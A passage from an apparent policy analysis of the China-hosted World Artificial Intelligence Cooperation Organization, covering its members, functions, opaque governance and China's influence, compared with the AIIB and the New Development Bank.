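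Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. No Western country joined at the July signing. But Kazakhstan and South Africa signed both the agreement and September's call for control of frontier models, so at least some governments don't think they have to choose between the two.

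WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems compatible and supporting open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). President Xi has also promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. These plans address the G77's complaints about skills and infrastructure much more directly than an inspectorate would. The plans don't include inspecting developers or ruling on whether a model is dangerous, so anyone who captured WAICO would gain influence over standards and aid, but not the power to clear or condemn a company.

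Little public information is available about how members will govern WAICO. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the organisation's purposes and its Shanghai headquarters, but no voting rule, budget or procedure for choosing its head. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces the decision but not the agreement. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, wrote in August that little was known about WAICO's functioning or funding.

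China proposed WAICO and hosts it. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* (He) predicts that China will also provide much of the money for projects in member countries. China seems to keep the treaty's official records too, because when Russia accepted the agreement on 18 November, its government told the foreign ministry to notify China's government (Казаков 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). None of these roles is improper, and the United States hosts the UN. But together they give China several ways to influence the organisation, and none of the accounts cited here describes a safeguard against that, such as a cap on China's contribution or a rule that the director must come from another country.

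Blablová suggests that WAICO may mostly repackage aid that China already gives to individual countries, while building a group of states that supports China's positions at the UN. Members that need cheap models and trained staff might knowingly accept that trade, and American offers also come with conditions. CSIS notes that a 2025 executive order on AI exports aims to get other countries to adopt American standards and governance models along with the technology.

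He compares WAICO to two development banks that China helped create, with very different rules. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, China has about 26% of the votes and the most important decisions need 75%, so China can block them alone. At the New Development Bank in Shanghai, the five founders (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) began with equal votes and no veto, and the first president was Indian. China has therefore accepted equal voting power in an organisation it hosts, at least when the other founders included large powers.

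WAICO's smaller members have less bargaining power than India did. But a Chinese official told Chatham House that Beijing wants to expand the membership greatly, which gives governments that haven't yet ratified some leverage. They could ask for equal votes, a published budget and a first director from outside China before they commit.
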